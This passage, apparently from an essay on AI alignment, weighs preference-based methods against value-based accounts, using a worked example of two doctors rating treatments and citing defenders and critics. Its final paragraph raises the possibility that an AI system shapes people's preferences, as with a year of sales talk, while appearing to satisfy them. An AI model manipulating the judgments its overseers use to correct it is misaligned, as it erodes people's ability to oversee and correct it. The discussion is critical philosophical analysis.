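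*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Two doctors might both rate the treatments at 5, 5 and 7, one favoring c because it is cheap and the other because it has a long safety record. If the price of c rises, only the first has a reason to change the ratings. A defender of blends can include prices and safety records in the description of the outcomes, but nobody can tell from the original three ratings which details to include. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of substituting preferences for values to revealed preference theory, the economic approach that infers what people prefer from what they choose.

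Preference-based methods also have defenders. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, compares them to approaches in political philosophy that try to reduce injustice without first describing a perfectly just society. In a later article, Pattison argues that the methods' supposed defects are strengths, because comparing particular options and continually revising the results can reduce obvious harms even when nobody agrees on fixed principles. On this view, a blend that captures a person's values incompletely is good enough if it improves on what came before, and we can correct the weights when it goes wrong.

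That is a good defence of blends for mistakes that people can recognize, but it is weaker when the AI systems influence the judgments we use to correct them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people or shapes what they want. Refitting the blend to the doctor's new ratings would give weights of ⅞ and ⅛ and an ε of 0, whether the doctor had learned something about treatment a or had only listened to a year of sales talk.
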